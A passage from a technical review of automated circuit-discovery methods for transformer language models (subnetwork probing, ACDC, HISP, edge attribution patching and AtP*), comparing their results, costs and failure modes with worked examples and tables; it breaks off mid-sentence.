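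Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched for a part of the model that could already do the task. They kept BERT's pretrained encoder weights fixed and trained hard concrete masks that could switch weights off, along with a classification head that turns the encoder's output into labels. The masks used the same limits as before, −0.1 and 1.1. The penalty was zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily for the next half, and stayed constant for the rest, so the masks could adapt to the task before they had to become sparse.

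A single mask can cover one weight, one neuron's weights, or an entire weight matrix. This let Cao and colleagues vary the probe's complexity, which they measured as the number of bits needed to write down its parameters. Each mask takes one bit. The parameters of an ordinary probe are real numbers, and they plotted its complexity twice, counting each parameter as 1 bit and then as 32 bits.

The subnetwork probe was compared with an MLP probe, a small network with one hidden layer on top of the frozen encoder. At full width, the MLP probe has about 1.2 million weights in two matrices. With one mask for each of 72 weight matrices, the subnetwork probe needed only 72 bits, not counting the classification head that both probes had to train. It still did well at part-of-speech tagging and at dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words. The MLP probe's accuracy dropped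 sharply at around 20,000 bits, even at 1 bit per parameter.

To check how much a probe learns by itself, Cao and colleagues also ran it on damaged copies of BERT. In one they replaced the encoder's weights with random values and kept the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. In the other they randomised both. A good probe should score high on the real model and low on these two. The subnetworks below have one mask per neuron, and fine-tuning means training all the weights:

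| Task | Version of BERT | Subnetwork | MLP probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Pretrained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Everything reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Pretrained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Everything reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entity recognition | Pretrained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
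| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Everything reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On the pretrained model, the subnetwork beats the MLP probe on every task, by the widest margin in dependency parsing. The claim that it also scores lower on random models, meaning copies with reset weights, is less well supported. In part-of-speech tagging it scores higher than the MLP probe on both reset copies, and in dependency parsing with a reset encoder the two score almost the same. It scores much lower only in named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations), and only with everything reset. A fairer summary is that the gap between the pretrained model and a reset copy is wider for the subnetwork in all six comparisons, though by less than a point in one.

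The fine-tuning column shows why the encoder's weights should stay fixed. Even with everything reset, training all the weights reaches 74.48 on dependency parsing, close to what the MLP probe gets from the real BERT. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence of what the network could do before.

The masks also show which layers a task relies on. Cao and colleagues raised the penalty as far as they could while staying within 10% of fine-tuned accuracy, then counted the weights left in each layer. Part-of-speech tagging relied on the lowest layers, dependency parsing on somewhat higher ones, and named entity recognition on higher ones still. In the models with a reset encoder, the remaining weights were spread evenly across layers. The penalty can be raised too far. At the strongest setting they tried, the subnetwork of the pretrained model scored 84.86 on part-of-speech tagging,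 below the 86.10 scored by the subnetwork of the model with a reset encoder.

### A subnetwork can outperform its model

Keeping the weights fixed prevents the drift that Voita and colleagues observed, but it does not guarantee that the full model uses the subnetwork, because removing weights changes what the remaining ones compute. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers taught an image network new tasks only by masking its weights, and other work in which researchers used masks on language models instead of fine-tuning them.

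In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate artificially generated English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. When such a phrase modified an indirect object, the full model translated 47.0% of sentences correctly, while a subnetwork found by subnetwork probing translated 91.4% correctly. When the phrase modified the subject, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 57.0%, with large differences between runs.

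Kumon and Yanaka take this as a sign that the model had developed a partial solution that its overall output concealed. However, they trained the masks on sentences of the new type, which gave the masks information about the task that the model never received. The subnetwork also did not depend entirely on grammatical structure. When they erased the information about which phrases modify indirect objects, accuracy fell but stayed well above zero.

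A subnetwork that is right nearly twice as often as the full model does not accurately describe how the model translates these sentences. The mismatch arises because Cao and colleagues trained their masks to produce correct labels, so a mask that corrects the model's mistakes lowers the loss. A circuit has to reproduce the model's own behaviour, so its masks must be trained to match the full model's output. Like the gradient score for heads, subnetwork probing ablates to zero and cannot select single connections between components. Conmy and colleagues later adapted the method to circuits to compare it with ACDC, and Edge Pruning moved the gates onto the edges.

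## ACDC: testing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) selects individual connections, or edges, whereas the earlier masking methods selected heads or weights. Conmy and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. ACDC runs the same kind of experiment on every edge and applies the same rule to each result.

### The algorithm

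The user supplies the model's graph G, a set of clean prompts, a corrupted prompt to go with each, and a threshold τ above zero. ACDC runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores all the activations. It then prunes a copy of the graph, H, which starts with every edge of G:

1. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes before the nodes that feed into it.
2. Take the first node, v, and pick one edge that enters it from an earlier node, w.
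3. Run H on the clean prompts with this edge carrying its corrupted value, as all the previously removed edges already do.
4. Remove the edge for good if the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than τ. Otherwise keep it.
5. Test the other edges into v in the same way, then move on to the next node.

The condition for removal in step 4 is

KL(G, H without w → v) − KL(G, H) < τ

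where each KL divergence is an average over the prompts.

The order of the nodes matters because a node can only affect the output through the edges that leave it. ACDC has already decided which of those edges to keep when it reaches the node. If none are left, corrupting the node's inputs doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes all the edges into it too. ACDC therefore removes a whole branch of the graph once the branch loses its last connection to the output.

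Each test compares the smaller graph with the current H, so τ limits how much a single removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. Suppose τ is 0.05 and H has a divergence of 0.10. ACDC removes one edge, which raises the divergence to 0.14, and then another, which raises it to 0.18. Each removal adds only 0.04, but together they add 0.08, which is more than τ. Researchers therefore can't infer the final circuit's faithfulness from the threshold. They usually run ACDC at many thresholds, which gives a range of circuits from small to large.

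### The cost of a run

ACDC computed the divergence of the current H in the previous step, so each test takes one new forward pass. Testing the 32,923 edges of GPT-2 small therefore takes at most about 33,000 passes over the prompts, plus one to store the corrupted activations and one to record the full model's predictions.

A graph with n nodes and one edge per pair has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write that the number of passes grows exponentially, but one test per edge would not give exponential growth. The episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* correct a remark by Conmy about compute to "quadratic in nodes".

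ACDC's running time varies widely in practice. One IOI run took 8 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, using a graph that did not split heads into queries, keys and values. Conmy and colleagues report that runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. On GPT-2 Large, a larger model in the same family, *Query Circuits* (2025) measured about 5 hours for a single prompt, compared with less than 10 seconds for two later gradient-based methods. The paper counts two forward passes per edge and rejects ACDC as a basis for its own method because of the running time.

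### Turning two pruning methods into rivals

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with adapted versions of two earlier methods, subnetwork probing and HISP, which scores attention heads using gradients. Both methods originally used zero ablation and measured success by a training loss.

For HISP, they replaced the loss with a task metric F and measured each component against its corrupted output. The score of a component C became

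I = average over prompts of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x) |

where x is the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Setting C(x′) to zero gives back the original form. They scored each head's query, key and value separately, added the MLPs, and kept the normalisation by layer. Keeping the top k components for every possible k gives a series of circuits.

Subnetwork probing needed more changes. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier on top of the model and trained the gates to minimise KL divergence from the full model's output, where the original had trained them to predict correct labels. They also changed what a closed gate does. A gate with value z now passes on

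z · C(x) + (1 − z) · C(x′)

so an open gate gives the clean output and a closed one gives the corrupted output. At the end they rounded every gate to 0 or 1, and they varied the penalty from 0.01 to 250 to get circuits of different sizes.

Both adapted methods still choose whole components, and their circuits contain all the edges between the ones they keep.

### ROC curves

Conmy and colleagues used circuits that researchers had found by hand as the reference and measured how well each method recovered their edges. The true-positive rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method includes, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes. Each setting of the threshold, the penalty or k gives one pair of rates. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under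 it (AUC) summarises the method's performance in one number. A perfect method scores 1. For a method that ranks edges, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it, so a random ranking scores about 0.5.

ACDC and similar methods produce only a limited number of circuits, which leaves gaps between the points on the ROC curve. Conmy and colleagues filled these gaps with what they call pessimistic segments, which give no credit for circuits the method did not produce. Suppose a method finds a single circuit, with a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Straight lines from that point to the corners of the plot give an area of 0.75, while pessimistic segments, which stay at 0.6 until the right edge, give 0.54. Under this convention, an AUC below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the method did worse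 than chance.

A low false-positive rate can also be misleading, because circuits are so small. In the Greater-Than task described below, the reference circuit has 262 edges, and nearly 32,700 edges lie outside it. A method with a false-positive rate of 1% would include about 327 wrong edges, which is more than the number of edges in the circuit.

### Recovering circuits found by hand

Three of the reference circuits come from trained language models. The first is for IOI, the task with "Mary" and "John". The second is for Greater-Than, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied by hand in GPT-2 small. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and the model should continue with a number above 17. The metric is the probability of such numbers minus the probability of the others. The third circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak had found, is for Docstring, where a four-layer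 model without MLPs has to predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

With corrupted activations and KL divergence, ACDC had the highest edge-level AUC on all three:

| Task | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |

ACDC has an advantage in this comparison because the other two methods cannot choose individual edges. Conmy and colleagues therefore also scored all three on whether they found the right components. ACDC still led, scoring 0.950, 0.890 and 0.880 against 0.928, 0.827 and 0.842 for subnetwork probing.

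The HISP column is harder to trust. As Syed and colleagues point out, the KL divergence between the intact model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero. A gradient score computed from KL divergence on the intact model should therefore be zero for every component, and it is unclear what ranking produced these AUCs. HISP's results on the task metrics are also identical to three decimal places whether the ablation uses corrupted activations or zeros, although the formula differs between the two. The comparison with subnetwork probing is more informative, and ACDC leads by 0.045 to 0.047 on each task.

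The paper's best-known result is a single run on Greater-Than, in which ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five component types that the manual study had described. The run used the task's probability difference as its metric, with τ at 0.01585, rather than the KL divergence that Conmy and colleagues recommend. It found only about a quarter of the manual circuit's 262 edges, so it is good evidence that ACDC can avoid false positives but weaker evidence that it finds every edge in a circuit.

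The IOI run was similar. With 50 prompts from one template and τ at 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. These nine are enough to do the task. The paper contradicts itself about their types, listing heads that attend to the previous token among the recovered classes in one passage and reporting none in the next.

On Docstring, the small circuits that best match the manual circuit perform the task poorly. With τ at 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of the model's 1,377 edges. It recovered five of the heads in the manual study, plus a sixth that Heimersheim and Janiak had added later to improve performance. It missed one head that they considered supportive but not essential. This circuit's average logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it usually preferred a wrong variable name. The 37-edge manual circuit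 scored about the same, at −1.6. Lowering τ to 0.005 gave a 258-edge circuit that included the missing head and scored 0.58. A method can therefore have a high AUC, which measures agreement with earlier researchers, and still find circuits with poor faithfulness.

Mathwin and colleagues applied ACDC to a behavior for which no circuit was already known: how GPT-2 small picks the pronoun in sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't". They gave the important token positions their own nodes. In the resulting circuit, the node with the most incoming edges was the layer 7 MLP at the word "is", which lies between the name and the position where the model predicts the pronoun. Attention patterns and further patching experiments supported the idea that information about the name passes through "is". A method that only relates the output to the input words could not have found this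 intermediate step.

### A test without an answer key

Hand-found circuits may contain mistakes, so Conmy and colleagues also compared the methods on how closely a circuit of a given size reproduced the model's output. The model had two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and 305 edges. The task was induction, in which a model repeats a pair of tokens it has seen before, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". ACDC did slightly better for circuits with more than about 20 edges. In one version of the paper, they also counted the circuits that no other circuit beat on both size and divergence from the model's output. ACDC and subnetwork probing tied at nine out of 21 when the ablation used corrupted activations.

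A method that searches hard enough may find a subgraph that produces the right output even in a network that lacks the mechanism. To test for this, Conmy and colleagues permuted parts of the model's attention weights and then searched the scrambled model for circuits that matched the original model. HISP and subnetwork probing both made some progress with zero ablation, and subnetwork probing also made some with corrupted activations. They conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that do not exist.

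### Sensitivity to the metric and the ablation

ACDC's results depend heavily on two choices the user makes before the search starts. The table gives its edge-level AUC for each combination. The last two tasks have no KL results because the models output lists of numbers rather than probabilities.

| Task | KL, corrupted activations | Task metric, corrupted activations | KL, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
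|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| tracr-xproportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| tracr-reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

Replacing KL divergence with the task metric hardly changes ACDC's results on Docstring, but ACDC loses its lead on the other two language tasks, Greater-Than and IOI. With the task metric and corrupted activations, HISP scores 0.706 on Greater-Than and 0.836 on IOI, and subnetwork probing scores 0.812 and 0.707. Conmy and colleagues attribute the problem to over-optimisation, in which the search moves towards a circuit that performs the task better than the model does.

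They tried two other rules for removal. One depends on whether a removal moves the circuit's score further from the full model's score, in either direction. In an early run on IOI with a rule of this type, the logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the circuit found by hand. Whether ACDC kept an edge then depended on whether the score was above or below the target when it tested that edge. The other rule removes an edge only if the score changes by less than τ in either direction, and it did worse than the plain logit difference on IOI.

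The tasks at the bottom of the table come from tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The correct circuit is known in advance, which is not true of any trained language model. One program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x, and its circuit has 10 edges. The other reverses a list, and its circuit has 15. The corrupted input for each example is another example from the dataset. Conmy and colleagues also had to scramble the encoding of token positions in the corrupted inputs, because positions are the same in every input and a component that depends only on position would otherwise have looked irrelevant.

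With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both tracr circuits perfectly at any threshold. Conmy and colleagues did not find this surprising, because almost all the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and zero is a natural value for a component that is switched off. Zero is not a natural value in a trained model, and on IOI with KL divergence, switching from corrupted activations to zeros lowers ACDC's AUC from 0.869 to 0.539. The perfect scores on tracr are therefore weak evidence of how ACDC will perform on a language model.

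With corrupted activations, the tracr results are poor, and Conmy and colleagues report them inconsistently. According to the main text, ACDC has a higher AUC than both rivals on IOI, Greater-Than and tracr-reverse, "and hence overall is the optimal algorithm". But in the appendix table, HISP has by far the highest AUC on tracr-reverse, at 0.577, compared with 0.200 for ACDC and 0.193 for subnetwork probing. The main text's list also omits Docstring, where ACDC does have the highest AUC, so Conmy and colleagues may have confused the two tasks.

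The averages across all five tasks, using KL divergence wherever it applies, are 0.717 for ACDC, 0.709 for HISP and 0.657 for subnetwork probing, so ACDC and HISP nearly tie for first place. Another version of the paper reports averages of 0.596 for ACDC, 0.407 for HISP and 0.692 for subnetwork probing, which would put subnetwork probing first. The claim that ACDC is the best of the three overall is therefore weak, although it does well on language tasks with the recommended settings.

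*Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a page of Bau Lab course notes, calls ACDC's results relatively poor. It attributes the ACDC paper's influence to the ideas that an algorithm can find circuits and that researchers can test such algorithms on known circuits.

### Heads that work against the answer

With logit difference as the metric, ACDC did not find heads 10.7 and 11.10 at any threshold. These are the two heads in the manual IOI circuit that lower the logit of the name they attend to, so removing either one raises the logit difference. ACDC accepts every removal that improves the score, however small τ is. Other methods that search for components that help with the task will also tend to discard these heads.

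KL divergence should do better, since a circuit that is too confident also differs from the model, but Conmy and colleagues found the two negative heads only at very low thresholds. With τ at 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the value in the nine-head run, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. These included edges between the negative heads, but the circuit also contained many heads that the manual study had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

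Part of the difficulty is that errors can cancel. Once ACDC has removed some heads that support the right name, the circuit is less confident than the full model. Removing a head that opposes the right name then brings the circuit's output closer to the model's, and the KL divergence may fall. Both removals make the circuit's internals less like the model's, even though the outputs stay similar. *APP* (2025) still lists lost negative components and noisy circuits as drawbacks of automated methods such as ACDC.

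### Redundant components and the order of the search

The example with two redundant components, where y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), shows what a greedy search does with a backup. Let the drop in y take the place of KL divergence and let τ be 0.5. On the clean prompt, a = b = 1 and y = 1. ACDC corrupts a first and gets

y = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1

The output has not dropped, so a goes for good. ACDC then corrupts b while a stays at 0:

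y = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 0

The drop of 1 exceeds the threshold, so ACDC keeps b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a instead. Either way, the circuit is faithful but incomplete. Unlike the gradient score, ACDC keeps one of the two, because it tests b after removing a.

Conmy and colleagues describe the same failure in an appendix on OR gates. They built a one-layer transformer with two heads that both output 1, and an MLP that computes

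1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the outputs of the heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head is active and 0 if neither is. ACDC recovered one head, HISP recovered neither, and subnetwork probing recovered one head along with several nodes that play no part. HISP fails here because 1 − x − y equals −1 when both heads are active, and ReLU is flat for negative numbers, which makes both gradients zero.

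When two components are redundant, only the order of the tests determines which one ACDC keeps. By default, it tests the edges into a node from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. Among exact duplicates, it keeps the one it tests last, which is the one in the earliest layer or, within a layer, the lowest-numbered head. In the induction experiment, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by testing each layer's heads in the opposite order. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this dependence on order as a weakness that methods with learned edge masks avoid, though those methods have their own settings to tune.

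Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, argue that the problem lies in the objective as much as in the search. They divide the ways several inputs can affect a component into three types: AND, OR and ADDER, in which the inputs add up. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the ANDs and ADDERs but only one edge of each OR. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size should therefore drop the backup edges in each OR, as ACDC does.

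Chen and colleagues suggest also running the search in the denoising direction, which finds both inputs of an OR. But a greedy denoising search finds only one input of an AND, where y = ab. Restoring a alone leaves y at 0, so the search treats a as unimportant and leaves it at its clean value of 1. Restoring b then gives y = 1, so the search keeps only b. Ordinary ACDC finds both inputs of an AND. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the circuits from the two directions, which for ACDC means testing the edges twice.

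## Attribution patching and its extension to edges

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge because each test measures an actual change in the model's output. In the 2023 post *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating those changes from gradients instead. The post grew out of an unfinished project at Anthropic from early 2022. Nanda recommended the technique as a fast way to generate hypotheses for slower methods to check. Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues used it to build a complete circuit-discovery algorithm, edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every edge and keeps those with the highest scores.

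### A straight-line estimate of a patch

Take one activation, with value z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, and let m be the task metric, such as the logit difference. Treat m as a function of this activation alone, while the model recomputes everything downstream. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run changes the metric by m(z′) − m(z). A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value replaces the curve with its tangent:

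m(z′) − m(z) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

Here the gradient comes from the clean run. The right-hand side is the attribution score. A negative score means that patching should lower the metric, so the activation supports the behaviour.

Three passes are enough to compute the formula for every activation in the model. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the values of z and z′, and one backward pass from the metric gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes per prompt pair. Nanda estimates the difference for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation.

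Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run and multiplies it by z − z′ to estimate the effect of denoising. The technique works in both directions, and Syed and colleagues take the gradient on the clean run instead. The choice makes a large difference when components are redundant.

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes in activations. Nanda compared its estimates with the results of actual patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, for queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers, but poorly for the first MLP and for the residual stream as a whole. Part of the problem is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed size before it enters a component. Lengthening a vector makes no difference after rescaling, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. A single head's output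 is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the stream, so the distortion is slight. Replacing the whole stream is a much larger change, and the estimate becomes inaccurate.

Non-linear functions with flat regions cause a different error. If an activation starts in a flat region and the patch moves it out, the gradient is close to zero and the estimate misses the effect. If the patch moves it into a flat region, the estimate is too large. Nanda considers missed effects much worse than overestimates, because researchers can check the highest-scoring activations with real patches but will probably never look at low-scoring ones.

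### The link to pruning

If the corrupted value z′ is zero, the score becomes −z · ∂m/∂z. Michel and colleagues used the same estimate for the effect of removing an attention head, but with the loss in place of the metric. Conmy and colleagues make this connection explicit in an appendix, where they state that HISP with corrupted activations equals attribution patching up to the absolute value. Unlike attribution patching, HISP also divides each score by the norm of its layer's scores.

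Nanda seems to have reached the formula without drawing on the pruning literature. The post's related work covers activation patching and gradient-based explanations of model outputs, but not pruning, and Nanda had not come across earlier work that used gradients to approximate patches. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, later cited Michel and colleagues and Molchanov and colleagues for similar formulas.

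The ACDC paper had therefore already tested a method very close to attribution patching on components, HISP, which did worse than ACDC with KL divergence on all three language tasks. However, HISP could not choose individual edges, a limitation that scoring edges directly removes.

### Scoring an edge

A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. A small change in one term affects the component exactly as much as the same change in the whole sum, so every edge into component v has the same gradient, whichever component it comes from. Write gᵥ for the gradient of the metric at v's input, counting only the influence that passes through v. The score of the edge from u to v is then

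score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · gᵥ

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that u's output changes by (−2, 1) between the clean and the corrupted prompt, and that gᵥ is (0.3, −0.1). The score is

(−2)(0.3) + (1)(−0.1) = −0.7

so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.7. Now let u also feed a second component, w, whose gradient is (0.1, 0.4). The score of that edge is −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2. If u has no other edges, attribution patching on the whole component gives the sum of the two, −0.5, which hides the fact that they work against each other. EAP can keep one and drop the other.

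Three passes are still enough, because each component needs only one difference and each input only one gradient. Each edge then requires a dot product. The number of dot products grows with the square of the number of components, and Kramár and colleagues calculate that in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the dot products already take more computation than the vectors that go into them. Even so, they take much less computation than running a forward pass for every edge.

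Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's score on each prompt pair, average these values over the pairs, and keep the k edges with the highest averages. Varying k gives circuits of every size from a single run, whereas ACDC needs a new search for each threshold.

Nanda deserves part of the credit for extending attribution patching to edges. The 2023 post describes a way to score the connection between two components, called "direct attribution path patching", which uses the formula above but takes the gradient from the corrupted run. Nanda applied it to every pair of heads on IOI. Few pairs stood out, and the strongest included some of the key edges in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. For example, the strongest influence on head 9.9, a name mover, came through its query from the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Nanda also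 hoped that attribution patching could speed up ACDC, which was still in development.

Syed and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation of the single backward pass follows Nanda's argument. They added the rule for turning scores into a circuit, the name EAP, and the comparison with ACDC. Kramár and colleagues cite both Nanda's work and that of Syed and colleagues for the extension to edges, which is fairer than crediting either alone.

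### Why EAP cannot use KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence as the metric for ACDC. Its gradient on the intact model is zero, which cast doubt on HISP's results with it and rules it out for EAP. To see why, let P be the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q the distribution after a patch. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of token j is

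∂KL(P‖Q)/∂(logit j) = Qⱼ − Pⱼ

On the clean run nothing has been patched, so Q equals P and this derivative is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient is zero at every activation, so every edge gets a score of zero.

Real patches do not have this problem. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 and one other word 0.1, and a patch changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. ACDC would measure that rise, while a first-order estimate from the clean run would be zero.

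Syed and colleagues therefore used the task metrics, such as the logit difference on IOI. ACDC does much worse with these metrics on IOI and Greater-Than, partly because it discards edges that work against the right answer. EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so an edge that works strongly against the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

The scores on IOI fit this description. Edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, and edges from the two heads that make the correct name less likely had mostly positive ones. Scores for edges from heads earlier in the circuit were centred on zero. Only six edges outside the reference circuit had a score above 0.25 or below −0.25.

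### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with two versions of ACDC, one using KL divergence and one using the task metric, on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. They used the circuits from earlier manual studies as the reference. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks. ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third, presumably Docstring, where its AUC of 0.982 in the earlier tests left almost no room for improvement.

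Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but their ROC curves leave out HISP and subnetwork probing, so for those two the claim depends on ACDC's earlier results. The claim also depends partly on compute. They were wrong that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially, but the gap is still wide. On GPT-2 small, EAP needs three passes and ACDC needs about 33,000. To check EAP's estimates, they also wanted to rank edges by their real patching effects, but this took too much compute on GPT-2 small, so they did it only for Docstring.

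Syed and colleagues also note that a comparison of this kind is impossible on a task that nobody has studied by hand.

### Weak estimates and good rankings

It is surprising that EAP outperforms ACDC, because it only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes. Syed and colleagues first checked whether EAP's estimates were very accurate. They plotted the estimated effect of each edge against its actual patching effect on Docstring, which they chose because the model is small, and found a weak correlation, with an R² of 0.27.

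The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is weak evidence for that, because a correlation this weak would produce a slope close to one half even if the estimated and real effects were equally spread out. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, about 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, about 1.02, which means the estimated and real effects did have nearly the same spread.

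Some edges had inflated scores. For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the logit difference as it changed. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope gave too large an estimate. The other outliers they examined were all edges from the model's embeddings, the vectors that encode tokens and positions. A mixture of two such vectors matches no real token or position, and they suspect that the model responds strangely to it.

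None of this need ruin a ranking. AUC depends only on whether circuit edges rank above the others, while R² also depends on the size of the errors. Consider six edges, the first three of them in the circuit:

| Edge | In the circuit | Real effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | No | 0 | 0 |

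The estimate for edge 3 is far too high, and R² is only 0.12. Every circuit edge still ranks above every other edge, so the AUC is 1. In a real model, most edges have almost no effect and their estimates are mostly small too, so circuit edges are easier to separate from the others than one would expect from the correlation.

The real patching effect may also be a poor guide to the reference circuit. When backup heads compensate for a patched name mover, its measured effect shrinks, even though the hand-drawn circuit includes it. Nanda points out that this compensation is strongly non-linear. The backup heads cancel the effect of a full patch but not of a partial one, so a linear estimate can give a redundant head a large score even when the real patch does almost nothing. The error in the estimate then moves the ranking closer to the hand-drawn circuit. Michel and colleagues similarly found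 that pruning by gradient worked better than pruning by the measured effect of each removal.

How much each of these explanations contributes is unknown. The correlation comes from one task in a four-layer model and could be quite different on IOI or Greater-Than in GPT-2 small.

Real patches can still improve on the estimates. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on Docstring and then ran ACDC on the edges it kept, trying various thresholds for both methods. The combination matched the reference circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend using the two methods in this order. ACDC then needs only one pass per remaining edge, but it cannot restore edges that EAP dropped.

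### Two redundant components

In the example of two redundant components, where y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), EAP scores both components zero on the clean prompt, as HISP did. A more accurate estimate of the patching effect would still be zero, because patching either component alone leaves y unchanged.

Nanda's original direction instead ranks both components at the top. On the corrupted prompt a = b = 0, so the slope with respect to a is 1 − 0 = 1 and a's score is (1 − 0)(1) = 1. Component b also scores 1. A logical AND reverses the results for the two directions, so attribution patching misses the same components as the kind of patching it estimates.

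### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that included Nanda, studied where the approximation fails in larger models. They aimed to find the components with the largest real patching effects, averaged in absolute value over prompt pairs, and did not use circuits found by hand as the reference. They proposed running attribution patching first and then checking the highest-scoring components with real patches. These checks remove false positives, so they concentrated on important components that score too low. They identified two common causes of these low scores and combined the remedies in a method called AtP\*.

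The first cause is saturated attention. A head uses the softmax function to convert its raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on that position is a sigmoid of its raw score, and the sigmoid is almost flat where the weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose the sigmoid's input is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 after the patch. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so a linear approximation gives a drop of 8 · 0.0025 = 0.02, which is more than forty times too small.

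The remedy is to compute this one step exactly. For each patched query or key, AtP\* works out the new attention weights and multiplies their change by the gradient at the weights:

score = Σ over positions of [ (patched weight − clean weight) · ∂m/∂weight ]

The correction still uses a linear estimate for everything after the attention weights. For queries, it combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much compute as the attention step of a normal pass. Keys seem to need more, since a change in one key affects the weights for every later query. But when one raw score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to each other, which allows a shortcut. The whole correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

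The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is −1.00 and the indirect effect is +0.90, so the true total is −0.10. If non-linearities make the estimate of the indirect effect 10% too high, that estimate becomes +0.99 and the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of its true size.

To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. They call this GradDrop. With L layers, the score is

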